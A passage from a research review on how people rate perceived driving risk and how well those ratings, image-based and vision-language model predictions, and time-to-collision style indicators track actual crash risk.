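People rate empty roads similarly whether they see them in films or photographs. In the study by Charlton and colleagues, participants rated the New Zealand films and then still photographs of 12 of the locations. Average ratings of the photographs and films correlated at 0.93, and the photographs scored slightly higher, at 3.74 against 3.52. Because the same people rated both in one session, the way they used the scale for the films may have influenced how they used it for the photographs.

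Among the exceptions, a bridge and the crest of a hill seemed riskier in photographs, while a road with narrow lanes and a wooden edge rail seemed riskier on film. The crest may have seemed riskier in the photograph partly because viewers were left wondering what was on the other side, which the film soon showed.

The equipment had little effect on ratings. Charlton and colleagues showed films to one group in a simulator car and to a smaller group, whose eye movements they recorded, on a flat screen. Ratings averaged 3.41 in the simulator and 3.49 on the flat screen, and the two groups' ratings correlated at 0.78 across 20 locations.

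Individual ratings varied more than these averages. Some film clips overlapped, so participants unknowingly rated the same stretch of road twice. On one stretch, the average rating was 2.45 the first time and 2.54 the second, but one person's rating changed by 3.71 points. The average of 69 people is therefore much more reliable than one person's rating. Ratings might also differ for photographs of busy traffic, because photographs don't show speeds as a film would.

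### Four numbers for each driver

Averages also hide lasting differences between people. Chen, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the Individual Differences of Driver' Risk Perception*, fitted a separate model to each of the eight drivers in the obstacle experiment behind the driver's risk field. Their model, called Potential Damage Risk, predicts where the car and the obstacle will be at each future moment. It then imagines a collision at that moment and reduces the damage according to how far away the two still are in time and space:

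Risk = k × damage × e^(−A × seconds ahead) × e^(−B × metres apart)

The model takes the highest value over all moments within a time horizon T. It describes each driver with four numbers. T is how far ahead in time the driver looks, k is how seriously they take the damage, and A and B are how quickly their concern fades with time and with distance.

For an obstacle directly in the car's path, the metres apart fall to zero at the moment of impact, and the seconds ahead are then simply the TTC. The formula becomes:

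Risk = k × damage × e^(−A × TTC)

Even if TTC completely determined each driver's rating, drivers with different values of A would rate the same obstacle differently. Based on one driver's spoken numbers, a collision five seconds away kept 40 per cent of its weight, which makes A about 0.18 and the weight at two seconds 69 per cent. Chen and colleagues found that drivers differed by almost 60 percentage points at two seconds, so the least concerned driver's weight must have been around 10 per cent.

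| | Spoken numbers | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Average fit to one driver's responses (R²) | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Average time horizon | nearly 6 s | 4.2 s |
| Largest difference between drivers, time | nearly 60 points | about 20 points |
| Largest difference between drivers, distance | about 70 points | about 50 points |

Drivers' spoken ratings evidently varied more than their steering did. Chen and colleagues suggest that the ratings were immediate reactions to a sudden obstacle, and that drivers had calmed down by the time they steered. Noise is another likely reason, because each steering value averages four attempts while each spoken rating comes from just one. The driver whose concern faded most slowly also had the worst fit, with an R² of 0.70, because of some unexpected ratings for distant obstacles. Much of the 60-point difference could therefore come from that driver's unexpected ratings.

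The spoken numbers were also estimates of steering effort rather than risk, and each driver chose their own scale. Chen and colleagues had to rescale each driver's numbers separately, so k can't show whether one driver felt more at risk than another. They also chose T by inspecting the data, and fitted and tested the model on the same 77 stationary obstacles. The results are good evidence that drivers respond differently to the same obstacle, but they don't show that four numbers would predict the same drivers' ratings in moving traffic.

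### Experts and lay people

In 1992 Kruysse and Wijlhuizen found that experts (traffic engineers with safety training) and lay people were equally reliable when rating filmed traffic conflicts. Both groups seemed to judge danger by the same concept.

In a second experiment, the experts did not base their judgements on the aspects of a conflict that they considered important, and their ratings were only weakly related to violations of traffic rules. Raters' explanations may therefore show what they believe about danger but not how they judged it. The New Zealand drivers never mentioned poles or ditches when they explained their ratings, but this may not mean that they ignored them.

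The equal reliability of experts and lay people doesn't show that either group is accurate, since both could share the same mistakes. Experts can also disagree when they use different methods. The eight professional teams at Malmö often did, largely because they had different rules about what to record. For an ordinary rating task, though, a large group of lay people is probably better than a few experts, because averaging more ratings removes more of the noise.

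Driving experience may matter more than professional training. Charlton and colleagues describe a study in which Benda and Hoyos asked people to sort 39 traffic situations by how hazardous they were. Experienced drivers ordered them from less to more hazardous, while people with about half as much experience grouped them by type of hazard. Rating danger from 0 to 10 requires people to think of it as a quantity, which may come less naturally to newer drivers.

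Ratings can also vary with the rater's driving record. In Pelz and Krupat's lever experiment, students with no accidents or violations reported more risk between hazards than the other students did, and their ratings stayed high for longer at each hazard. This difference might not have shown up in peak ratings alone.

Evidence on age is mixed. Kanellaidis, Zervas and Karagioules found that risk ratings rose with age and were lower among drivers who thought themselves more skilled. Charlton and colleagues found no significant differences by age or gender, but with 69 participants they could easily have missed small ones.

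### Roles and context

Starkey and Charlton found that drivers gave lower risk ratings than observers, perhaps because people feel safer when they can brake or steer. Participants in the study by He and colleagues watched as passengers on a screen, without control and without feeling the car move. The researchers therefore advise against assuming that people in a real automated car would give the same absolute ratings. Comparisons between scenes are more reliable if the rater's role affects all the ratings about equally. It may not, because control helps most when the driver still has time to act.

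The rater's role matters partly because people consider more than danger. Charlton and colleagues describe a 1996 study by Groeger and Chapman, in which 64 people sat at the wheel of a partial car and answered questions about 24 filmed scenes. Their answers reflected how dangerous the scene was, how difficult it would be to drive, and how controllable or abnormal it seemed. People asked for a single risk rating may each combine these factors differently, and TTC measures none of them directly.

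Groeger and Chapman concluded that risk ratings are highly unreliable and easily distorted by context. Shinar's study found high reliability and the New Zealand averages were steady, which seems to contradict this, but those researchers repeated the same scenes under the same conditions. People can answer consistently within one session and still give quite different answers after different instructions or with a different set of scenes. Lewis-Evans had a similar worry about the order of Fuller's clips.

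In a 1978 experiment, Colbourn showed women photographs of road scenes and asked them to estimate the chance that they would need to make a driving manoeuvre. Colbourn told some to imagine a leisurely family drive in the country, and others to imagine being late for an appointment or taking a sick relative to hospital. The more stressful stories led to significantly higher estimates. No kinematic indicator could predict this difference, because the photographs were the same and only the instructions changed.

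## Predicting ratings from camera images and with AI models

He and colleagues' neural network received the vehicles' motion without the surroundings, whereas a still photograph shows the street and everyone on it but no motion. If a model can still predict how people rate photographs, its inputs may show which parts of a scene matter to the raters. But the inputs may also only be correlated with what matters, since one of the best predictors was something the raters could not see.

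### People and box sizes in 210 photographs

De Winter and colleagues took their 210 images from 26 drives around Karlsruhe, Germany, and collected about 650 ratings of each. When they split the raters into two halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.98, but an individual's ratings correlated with the overall average at only 0.41.

Both figures can be true. If each person's ratings correlate at 0.41 with the average, the ratings of any two people should correlate at about 0.41², or 0.17. Each half gave about 326 ratings per image, so the Spearman–Brown formula predicts:

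Reliability of 326 ratings = (326 × 0.17) ÷ (1 + 325 × 0.17) = 0.985

The average rating is therefore almost free of noise, even though any one person's rating predicts it poorly. A model could in principle predict the average nearly perfectly, and any variation it fails to predict reflects real differences between images.

Average risk ratings differed by country, and 43 per cent of the raters were Venezuelan. On a scale from 0 to 100, Americans averaged 37.8 and Ukrainians 24.2. But raters from different countries ranked the images similarly. The images' average ratings from the United States correlated at 0.82 with those from Ukraine and Russia combined, close to the 0.86 expected for random groups of that size.

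To describe the images, de Winter and colleagues used YOLOv4, a program that detects objects and draws a box around each one. They kept two features, the number of people and the average size of the boxes around road users, where size is the square root of the area in pixels. Together these correlated with the ratings at 0.62:

Predicted rating = 26.5 + 2.6 × people + 0.09 × average box size

Halving the distance to a car doubles its box size, so this feature mostly measures how close other road users are. The number of cars was a much weaker predictor (0.18 by itself), probably because many were parked.

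But because the formula averages the box sizes, adding a distant car can lower the predicted risk rating. For an image with one car in a 200-pixel box, the formula predicts a rating of 44.5. If a second car appears in the distance, in a 40-pixel box, the average size falls to 120 and the prediction falls to 37.3. People are unlikely to feel safer because there is another car further away. The feature works across these 210 images because large boxes usually mean close traffic, but raters can't be using the average itself.

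The correlation would probably be lower on new roads because De Winter and colleagues tested the formula on the same images they fitted it to. Images from one drive were only 2.6 to 5.6 seconds apart, so many show the same street. The largest underestimate was for a railway crossing, which people rated at 49.7. The formula, with speed added, predicted 30.4 because the other road users were far away and the program could not detect the railway.

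### Why photographs from faster cars looked safer

The camera car's speed was the best single predictor, correlating with the ratings at −0.63. Adding it to the model raised the model's correlation with the ratings from 0.62 to 0.75. Each extra metre per second lowers the new model's predicted rating by 0.7 points, so a photograph taken from a car travelling 10 m/s faster is predicted to be rated 7 points less risky.

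This result is compatible with the experiments in which people felt more at risk as speed rose. Those experiments changed the speed on one road, while de Winter and colleagues compared roads on which the driver had already chosen a speed. For example, a narrow street might be rated 40 at 8 m/s and 55 at 12 m/s, and an open road 20 at 25 m/s and 28 at 30 m/s. Going faster raises the rating on both roads. But if the driver chooses 8 m/s on the street and 25 m/s on the open road, the photograph taken at the higher speed gets the lower rating.

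The use of photographs may have strengthened the effect. The image rated riskiest showed an oncoming car close ahead, and de Winter and colleagues suspect that a film would have looked much less risky because the car carrying the camera had almost stopped. Photographs can't be the whole explanation, since Charlton and Starkey found an equally strong negative correlation between chosen speed and ratings of films.

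Raters never saw the speed, so it can't have influenced them directly. Speed predicts their ratings because the driver was responding to some of the same things they were, such as bends, narrow streets and people nearby. The formula would be a poor guide for making an automated car's passengers feel safe, because the easiest way to lower the predicted rating is to accelerate.

A model based on earlier research into perceived risk did worse. The thesis *Human driver risk perception model* used the same survey and took both the model's features and their weights from the literature. The model's predictions correlated with the ratings at only 0.28. Choosing the weights to fit the data raised the correlation to 0.57, and an ordinary regression reached 0.70. So the features from the literature were useful, but their weights were wrong for these photographs.

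### Vision-language models as raters

A vision-language model can answer questions about an image in words or numbers without anyone first choosing which objects to count. Driessen, Dodou and colleagues (2024), in *Putting ChatGPT vision (GPT-4V) to the test*, tried an early one on the same 210 photographs.

When GPT-4V received one photograph at a time, it gave a risk of 20 out of 100 in 74 per cent of its answers, and its average scores correlated with people's at only 0.38. It predicted people's ratings much better when Driessen and colleagues submitted four photographs together, rescaled the four scores and averaged the results over many random sets. People may also judge a scene partly by comparing it with others, since each rater saw 100 photographs in a row.

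The wording of the question also affected the correlation. A direct question about risk gave a correlation of 0.70, while questions about stress, comfort and confidence gave absolute correlations of 0.73 to 0.76. A question about the risk to pedestrians gave only 0.13. A score that combined 24 questions reached 0.78, and adding the two image features and speed raised the correlation to 0.83.

Adding GPT-4V's score to the regression also shrank the other predictors' weights. Each weight below is the number of standard deviations the rating changes when that predictor rises by one standard deviation.

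| Predictor | Weight without GPT-4V's score | Weight with it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Average box size | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Speed of the camera car | −0.46 | −0.27 |
| GPT-4V's score | – | 0.51 |

GPT-4V wasn't given the car's speed either, but adding its score as a predictor reduced speed's weight by about 40 per cent. This is consistent with speed being a proxy for visible features of the road. The weight for the number of people fell even more, so that number may also partly have been a proxy for the type of street, especially as only 15 per cent of the photographs contained anyone.

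Newer models have reached somewhat higher correlations with people's scores, but on a different task. Alam and Bazilinskyy compared several models with 1,438 people on confidence, apparently in crossing in front of automated cars with external displays. Gemma3:27B had the highest correlation when the models scored each image separately (0.85), and ChatGPT-4o had the highest when they had access to earlier images (0.81). Because the task differed, the 0.85 can't be compared directly with GPT-4V's 0.78. In *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT-4o came close to human judgements of visibility, traffic density and stop signs in 200 dashcam images. However, only two people had labelled the images, and the researchers had used most of the images to develop their prompts.

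A model can evidently also recognise what people find risky in a scene without measuring motion or working out time-to-collision well, just as people can. In *NuRisk*, Gao, Piccinini and colleagues (2025) gave vision-language models sequences of overhead drawings of traffic and asked for each road user's risk on a six-level scale. The correct answers came from formulas based on distance and time-to-collision, not from people. The best off-the-shelf model was right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for random guessing. A small model that Gao and colleagues trained for the task reached 41 per cent. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

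### Networks trained on rated driving footage

Two sets of risk ratings of clips from the nuPlan dataset can be compared more directly with TTC, because nuPlan combines video of real drives with the position and speed of every road user. In *Predicting Driver's Perceived Risk*, Huang, Yang and Hu (2025) showed 113 clips to 20 people on three screens, which included the mirror views. The video played only while a viewer held down a key from 1 (no risk) to 5 (high risk).

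Huang and colleagues then trained a neural network on the camera car's own motion, one of six types of road, and a risk value for each of up to 30 vehicles and 10 pedestrians. They calculated each value as:

Risk from one road user = time weight × distance weight × direction weight × energy

The energy term represents how bad a crash would be. The direction weight is highest for road users nearly straight ahead, where drivers look most. The time weight depends on how soon the road user will enter a zone around the car, which gets longer as the car goes faster:

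Time weight = 4 ÷ (4 + seconds until entry)

A road user who will enter in four seconds therefore counts half as much as one already inside.

When Huang and colleagues replaced these risk values with the inverse of TTC, the network's F1 score fell from 0.88 to 0.58. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.) Chen and colleagues' Potential Damage Risk scored 0.75 in the same test. These results suggest that TTC omits much of what viewers respond to, but the test set is too small for this to be strong evidence.

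The clips gave 4,446 labels, about one per second. Huang and colleagues treated a label as true only if enough viewers agreed on it, which left 775, or 17 per cent. The test set contained 218 of these, of which only six were in the highest category, which merged levels 4 and 5. The researchers then interpolated between real examples to create artificial ones until each of the four categories had 184 test examples. The results for high risk are therefore based on about six seconds of real driving, with one real example for about every 31 test examples.

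Huang and colleagues also report that accuracy rose from 67.8 to 87.9 per cent when they used the network to label the seconds on which viewers disagreed, then trained on its most confident labels. However, they measured the lower accuracy on all the test seconds and the higher one only on those where viewers agreed, so much of the gain could come from the easier test.

In *Research on a Driver's Perceived Risk Prediction Model Considering Traffic Scene Interaction* (Yang, Huang and Hu, 2025), 42 people rated about 24 minutes of nuPlan footage, and 40 gave usable data. Yang and colleagues predicted the ratings from the car's own motion, the Potential Damage Risk in front, behind and on each side, and weighted counts of vehicles and pedestrians. They evaluated the predictions by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random case from a category higher than a random case from outside it. An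 AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 0.753 |
| Network that also follows changes over time | 0.809 |
| The same, relating the car's motion to its surroundings | 0.895 |
| The same, trained separately for four groups of drivers | 0.949 |

Every row uses the same motion and scene data, so the rise from 0.809 to 0.895 comes from relating the two. This may help because hard braking means something different on an empty road than it does behind a lorry. Neither study tested how much the scene data add to motion data alone.

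In the last step, Yang and colleagues sorted people by gender, age, driving experience and driving style, which left about ten per group. Smaller groups contain fewer conflicting ratings of the same moment, so training on random groups of ten would be a useful check on the effect of sorting. They also took ten data points per second, so all the scores would be too high if neighbouring moments ended up in both the training and the test data.

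The number of pedestrians had no significant effect in this study (p = 0.12), unlike in the Karlsruhe photographs. Yang and colleagues suggest that the presence of pedestrians matters but their exact number doesn't. They also reminded participants in the instructions to attend to factors such as the distance and speed of vehicles, which may have contributed to the result.

### Warnings as a hazard approaches

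A more recent study, *Same Clip, Different Moment* (Vasileva, 2026), compares people with models at successive moments of the same event. Three people judged 820 five-second windows from 180 clips, mostly dashcam footage of accidents. For each window, they said whether they would issue a warning now and rated the risk from 0 (none) to 4 (critical), without knowing how the clip would end.

| End of the five-second window | Warnings | Average risk rating |
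|---|---|---|
| 1 s before the hazard's labelled start | 25% | 0.65 |
| 0.5 s after the labelled start | 56% | 1.50 |
| 0.5 s before the accident | 84% | 2.64 |

In clips without a hazard, people warned in 13 per cent of windows. In 35 of 120 accident clips, at least two of the three raters noticed trouble early, warning before the moment the dataset's labellers had marked as the start of the hazard.

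Two raters made the same decision about a warning 82 per cent of the time. Their agreement was 0.63 after correcting for chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They chose the same risk level 59 per cent of the time, but their agreement was 0.75 on a measure that also counts near matches. Raters probably agree more easily on accident footage than on ordinary street photographs, because the footage ranges from uneventful driving to the last half-second before a crash.

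Vasileva gave the same frames to six recent multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. For both people and models, she compared the risk rating just before the hazard's labelled start with the rating just after it. A clip scored 1 if the rating rose, 0.5 if it stayed the same and 0 if it fell. People averaged 0.73, and the six models averaged 0.06 to 0.18 lower.

The models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3-Flash warned too readily. A second before the labelled start, they warned in 57 and 47 per cent of clips respectively, while people warned in 25 per cent. Kimi-K3.1-Pro and Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL warned too late. Half a second before the accident, they had warned in only 59 and 19 per cent of clips respectively. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon came closest to people and matched the weakest of the three raters. Because there were only three raters, the comparison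 with people depends a good deal on who the raters were.

### Erasing or adding one road user

Agarwal and colleagues looked for the cause of a driver's response by removing each road user from their model's input. Similarly, Vasileva used an AI video editor to erase the road user involved in the accident from the video itself and fill in the background. She called the edited clips "temporal twins". For comparison, she also used the editor to change only that road user's colour, so that both versions contained traces of editing.

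In a sample of 100 clips checked by hand, the editor had erased the road user in 81. The table covers those 81 clips at half a second before the accident.

| Model | Shortfall against people (0–1 score) | Fall in warnings after erasing | Clips still drawing a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.06 | 77 points | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.06 | 69 points | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.14 | 62 points | 25 |
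| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 0.14 | 52 points | 10 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.18 | 41 points | 31 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL | 0.18 | 17 points | 8 |

Every model's warnings depended at least partly on the relevant road user. Nemotron had few warnings left mainly because it had produced few to begin with.

A person who had not seen the originals also judged the 100 edited clips. This observer warned in 13 of the 19 clips where the erasing had failed, but in only 6 of the 81 where it had worked. In four of those six, the camera car swerved for no visible reason. The street and the camera car's motion were therefore rarely enough to alarm this observer without the other road user. This is much better evidence of what a person responds to than a regression weight, although it comes from a single observer. It doesn't show which property of the road user mattered, because erasing someone removes their closeness,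 speed and vulnerability together.

In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, Van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025) had 32 people ride in a moving simulator and report their comfort continuously with a knob. The simulated car drove either calmly or dynamically and then stopped at a stop sign, where a pedestrian either crossed or was absent. Apart from the waiting time, the car moved in the same way with and without the pedestrian.

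The pedestrian made no difference to comfort in the calm ride but doubled the loss of comfort in the dynamic one. De Winter and colleagues' formula can't reproduce this, because it adds 2.6 points for every person however the car is driven. The researchers also filmed the passengers, but this helped little. Of the 24 people whose expressions they could analyse, 15 showed no detectable reaction, and software classified 8 of the other 9 as happy.

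The order of the rides may have affected the results, because everyone's first two rides had no pedestrian, and before the last four the researchers falsely told participants that the car might now hit one. Kinematics could also explain the main finding. TTC to the pedestrian fell faster and further in the dynamic ride, and it could not be computed in rides without a pedestrian. Researchers would need to keep the pedestrian in view but where the car could not hit them, for example behind a barrier, to separate the effect of a person's presence from that of the danger of hitting them.

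## Whether ratings or indicators come closer to crash risk

Researchers have mostly compared risk ratings with the accident records of places, and have tested whether kinematic indicators can distinguish the seconds before a crash from ordinary driving. Because these tests differ, no single figure shows which is closer to crash risk.

### Ratings against accident records

When Watts and Quimby ranked their 45 places by drivers' ratings and by accident rate, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.37. With 45 places, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.6.

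The accident data were sparse. Watts and Quimby counted reported daylight injury accidents within 100 m of each place over four years. Fifteen places had none, and the highest total was eight. The place drivers rated most dangerous, a rural T-junction with a restricted view, had the third-highest accident rate, which works out to about three accidents given its traffic flow. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8 accidents per four years.

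Chance variation on this scale limits how well even perfect ratings could do. For equally busy sites:

Highest possible correlation = √(V ÷ (V + M))

M is the average number of accidents per site, and V is the variance of the sites' true averages. With invented values of 2 for M and 1 for V, even perfect ratings would correlate with the accident counts at only 0.58. A correlation of 0.37 may therefore be less weak than it looks.

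In the original report, four of the five places that drivers rated most dangerous were among the ten with the highest accident rates. The exception was the hump-back bridge. Charlton and colleagues later made the ratings seem worse than they were by writing that the five highest-rated places had no crash history. In that report, this is true of the five most over-rated places, meaning those that ranked much higher for perceived risk than for accidents. A place can hardly be among the most over-rated unless it has few accidents, so it is not surprising that these five had none.

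The ratings agreed much better with a physical measure of danger. At 16 places where drivers could choose their own speed, Watts and Quimby measured how far ahead drivers could see and subtracted the distance the drivers needed to stop. The rankings by this safety margin and by perceived risk had a correlation of 0.80, and 0.88 for the 11 places on single carriageways. Drivers evidently recognised where they would struggle to stop for something just out of sight. Time-to-collision (TTC) doesn't reflect this danger until the obstacle appears.

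### How feeling unsafe lowers the crash count

If two sites are equally dangerous, the one that looks less safe often has fewer crashes, according to Beca's *Actual and Perceived Risk and Effects on Driver Behaviour Report* (2014). This is likely because drivers slow down where they feel at risk. A low crash count can mean either that a site is safe or that people drive carefully there because they feel at risk.

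Suppose that drivers' risk ratings of five bends are exactly proportional to the number of crashes each bend would have per 100 million vehicles if everyone took it at 100 km/h. The drivers slow down more for the bends they rate as riskier, and the crash rate rises with the cube of speed.

| Bend | Crash rate at 100 km/h | Rating | Speed drivers choose | Actual crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 100 km/h | 10.0 |
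| B | 20 | 4 | 85 km/h | 12.3 |
| C | 30 | 6 | 70 km/h | 10.3 |
| D | 40 | 8 | 65 km/h | 11.0 |
| E | 50 | 10 | 60 km/h | 10.8 |

The rank correlation between the ratings and the actual crash rates is only 0.3, although the drivers made no mistakes.

Adding a sixth bend with a hidden side road lowers the correlation to about −0.3. Drivers don't notice the side road, so they rate the bend 1 and don't slow down from 100 km/h. At that speed its actual crash rate is 30, more than twice that of any other bend. This one unnoticed hazard makes the ratings look misleading overall, although they are right about the other five bends.

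Whether this explains the 0.37 depends on what the drivers were rating. In the example, they rate how dangerous each bend would be at a fixed speed. If they instead rated the danger that remained after they slowed down, their ratings would follow the crash rates. Watts and Quimby asked drivers to rate the chance of a near miss while they drove at their own speed, and calculated the safety margins from those speeds. Both facts suggest that drivers were rating the remaining danger, in which case the feedback would weaken the correlation only slightly. But the ratings may have matched the margins simply because both depend on how far ahead drivers can see. Feedback is a more convincing explanation when people rate films or photographs, because they can't slow the car themselves.

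Drivers also don't always slow down enough. At a left-hand bend behind a 1.5 m hedge, nearly all of Watts and Quimby's drivers went too fast to stop within the distance they could see, and on average they would have needed another 21 m. Yet they ranked it the eleventh most dangerous of the 45 places, so they were aware of the risk. *The impact of arc visibility on curve negotiation* similarly reports that drivers slowed down only at the lowest level of visibility, and even then not enough to keep their position in the lane.

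Some hazards may produce no feedback. Beca found that drivers generally slowed down for bends, and sometimes for features such as the width of the road, but not for roadside hazards. If drivers don't slow down for a pole, its full effect remains in the crash record.

Drivers may not stay cautious when a road only looks more dangerous. In *The effects of changes in driver perception on rural curve negotiation* (1980), researchers altered three sites to make the curve look sharper, make the road look narrower or make drivers feel they were going faster. Approach speeds changed, but the effect disappeared within 30 days at two sites. Drivers who used the roads regularly had probably learned that the curves were no more difficult than before.

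### The gap between ratings and design scores

In *Subjective and objective evaluation of risk on roadway curves*, Kanellaidis and Dimitropoulos (1994) compared ratings of the Athens curves with a design guide, not with crashes, so the correlation of 0.78, though much more favourable to ratings, doesn't measure how closely they track crash risk. The figure is also imprecise. If it comes from five curves in two directions, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.95.

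They also suggest that accidents may be more frequent where perceived risk differs substantially from the design score. Charlton and colleagues note that two of the study's five curves were generally regarded as accident black spots and that the largest gap was at one of them, although the study gave no crash figures. In 2000, Kanellaidis, Zervas and Karagioules studied three road sections with 136 drivers and again linked such gaps to more accidents.

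The example of the six bends shows why this might happen. The hidden side road would raise a road-design score but not a risk rating, and the crashes occur where the score is high and the rating is low. Ratings could therefore help predict crashes even if they correlated weakly with crashes by themselves. So far the evidence comes from only a few roads, and researchers would need to test the idea on many sites with reliable crash counts.

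### Traffic conflicts and crash counts

Road-safety analysts use traffic conflicts to predict crashes because conflicts are much more common. The simplest calculation is:

Expected crashes = number of conflicts × probability that a conflict becomes a crash

Conflict counts can indicate crash risk only if the conflicts could have become crashes. Johnsson and Laureshyn (2022), in *Identification of evasive action in traffic interactions and conflicts*, argue that minimum time-to-collision fits this requirement poorly. By the time an analyst knows the minimum, the road users have already avoided the collision. Counting low minimum values therefore means counting successful escapes, which need not rise and fall with the number of crashes.

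Some researchers prefer the time-to-collision (TTC) at the start of the evasive action, when a crash could still either happen or be avoided. TTC is also more reliable then, because analysts can predict each road user's path from how others usually travel through the junction. They can no longer do this once someone brakes or swerves in an emergency.

Conflict counts predicted crash counts much better in earlier studies, where human observers identified the conflicts or strongly influenced how they were classified, than in more recent studies with automated detection. Johnsson and Laureshyn cite four studies from 1985 to 2017 for the better results but give no coefficients. The earlier and later studies probably also differed in their sites and definitions, so human judgement may not fully explain the difference. Still, this is some of the best evidence that people notice something relevant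 to crashes that minimum TTC doesn't measure.

Traffic volume complicates all such comparisons. Busy junctions tend to have more conflicts and more crashes, so almost any event that becomes more common with traffic will correlate with crashes. A conflict measure is useful only if it predicts crashes better than a vehicle count does.

Johnsson and Laureshyn also tried to automate the detection of evasive action. Their program compares a road user's path with about 50 paths of people who were not interacting with anyone. It treats two paths as similar if the average distance between them over the previous 1.67 seconds is no more than 0.75 m, and it marks the start of the evasive action when none of the 50 or so paths is still similar. The results agreed closely with those of four experienced observers. But the method fails when a road user is already reacting to someone else, and conflicts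 occur more often in those situations.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value methods don't require a fixed ratio of conflicts to crashes. An analyst might record the smallest post-encroachment time in each hour at a junction and fit a curve to these minima. A value of zero or less represents a crash, so the part of the curve beyond zero gives the expected crash rate, even if no crash happened during the recording. With one of the simplest curves, the Gumbel distribution, and when crashes are rare:

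Probability of a crash in one hour ≈ e^(−m ÷ b)

Here m is the most common hourly minimum and b measures how much the minima vary. If m is 1.5 seconds and b is 0.2 seconds, the probability is 0.00055, or about 4.8 crashes in a year of continuous traffic. If b is 0.15 seconds, the result is only 0.4 crashes a year, so a difference of 0.05 seconds in the estimate of b changes the prediction twelvefold.

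More data would make the estimate of the spread more certain, but the method assumes that crashes lie on the same curve as near misses. This is reasonable if a crash is a near miss in which someone reacted slightly too late, but less so if nobody reacts at all, as in the three slight collisions at Malmö.

### Indicators learned from driving data

Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*, use extreme value theory to score single moments. They trained a neural network on ordinary driving to learn what gaps between road users are normal at given speeds and angles. Their generalised surrogate safety measure (GSSM) then scores how unusually small a gap is:

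Score = log₁₀(ln 0.5 ÷ ln p), where p = share of similar encounters with a larger gap

The score is the logarithm of the number of similar encounters needed for an even chance of seeing a smaller gap. It is 0 if half of similar encounters have a larger gap, 1.8 if 99 per cent do, and 2.8 if 99.9 per cent do.

Jiao and colleagues tested GSSM on 110 crashes and 2,481 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. They compared the dangerous seconds with 3,777 safe periods. The table shows how well the indicators performed when set to catch at least 90 per cent of the events, and how early they gave a warning at their most accurate setting.

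| Indicator | Share of warnings that were correct | Average share of safe periods with a false alarm | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSSM | 81% | 27% | 2.6 s |
| Anticipated collision time | 80% | 44% | 2.8 s |
| Two-dimensional TTC | 67% | 86% | 2.8 s |
| Time advantage | 64% | 59% | 1.7 s |
| Emergency index | 54% | 75% | 2.3 s |

The first column gives the best result among settings that detect at least 90 per cent of events, and the second gives the average over all such settings. TTC performs reasonably well until the setting is strict enough to detect the last few events, when it gives false alarms in most safe periods. Some of those events probably had no finite TTC until very late. Anticipated collision time performs better because it doesn't require a collision course. It is almost the same as the "perceived TTC" that matched people's discomfort around e-scooters.

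The test has some weaknesses. Only 4 per cent of the events were crashes. The records did not say which road user was involved in each event, so Jiao and colleagues identified the road user by a vote among the indicators, including several versions of GSSM. They excluded events in which the vote gave no clear result, which left 2,591 of 4,875. This procedure may have favoured GSSM, and it removed many of the events that are hardest for indicators.

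Li and colleagues object that how unusual a gap is does not reliably show how dangerous it is. On a motorway where most drivers follow half a second behind the car ahead, GSSM would classify Car A as normal. They train their own model on comparisons instead, assuming that a moment shortly before a crash or near-crash is riskier than an earlier moment in the same event, that a moment from a dangerous event is riskier than one from a safe drive, and that a scene becomes riskier if, for example, the gap shrinks and nothing else changes.

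The model was trained on 180 dangerous and 129 safe sequences from the 100-Car study, an earlier American project, and tested on crashes from SHRP2. The false-alarm rates are again averages over settings that detect at least 90 per cent of events.

| Indicator | False alarms, 100-Car | False alarms, SHRP2 crashes | Average warning time, SHRP2 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on comparisons | 3% | 14% | 6.0 s |
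| GSSM | 17% | 24% | 2.6 s |
| Two-dimensional TTC | 20% | 48% | 1.8 s |
| Emergency index | 16% | 55% | 2.1 s |
| Time advantage | 16% | 56% | 0.8 s |

TTC isn't fitted to training data, so overfitting can't explain its decline on SHRP2. The crashes in SHRP2 may be harder to recognise from TTC than the mixture of crashes and near-crashes in the 100-Car data, or the reconstructed vehicle paths may be less accurate in SHRP2.

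The six-second warning time is impressive, but it may overstate how early the model detects a developing collision. Most of the training comparisons between dangerous events and safe drives could use any moment of the event, including the first. The model could therefore raise the alarm at the start of a recording only because the traffic resembles that in other dangerous recordings.

Both tests are also easier than real driving, because they leave out the safe periods most likely to cause false alarms, those with braking harder than 1.5 m/s², and include a far higher proportion of dangerous events than real driving does. A crash occurs in only about one in four million six-second periods, so an indicator that gave a false alarm in just 1 per cent of the safe ones would give about 40,000 false alarms for every crash. Many of these alarms might follow genuine near misses, but these tests can't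 show how many.

Another proposal, *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (2026), keeps a physical formula but allows for steering. It defines risk as the smallest constant relative acceleration, in any direction, that would prevent the collision. Car B could avoid hitting the car ahead by braking at 0.83 m/s² or by moving 1.8 m sideways in six seconds. The sideways move takes only 0.1 m/s², so Car B scores 0.1, while Car A still scores zero.

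### Hazards that ratings reveal or miss

Ratings seem most useful for dangers that drivers can see before anyone is on a collision course, such as a blind crest or a sharp bend. Indicators, especially those learned from data, are better suited to the last few seconds before two vehicles collide. Vasileva's raters usually recognised those seconds too, but nobody tested the indicators on the same footage.

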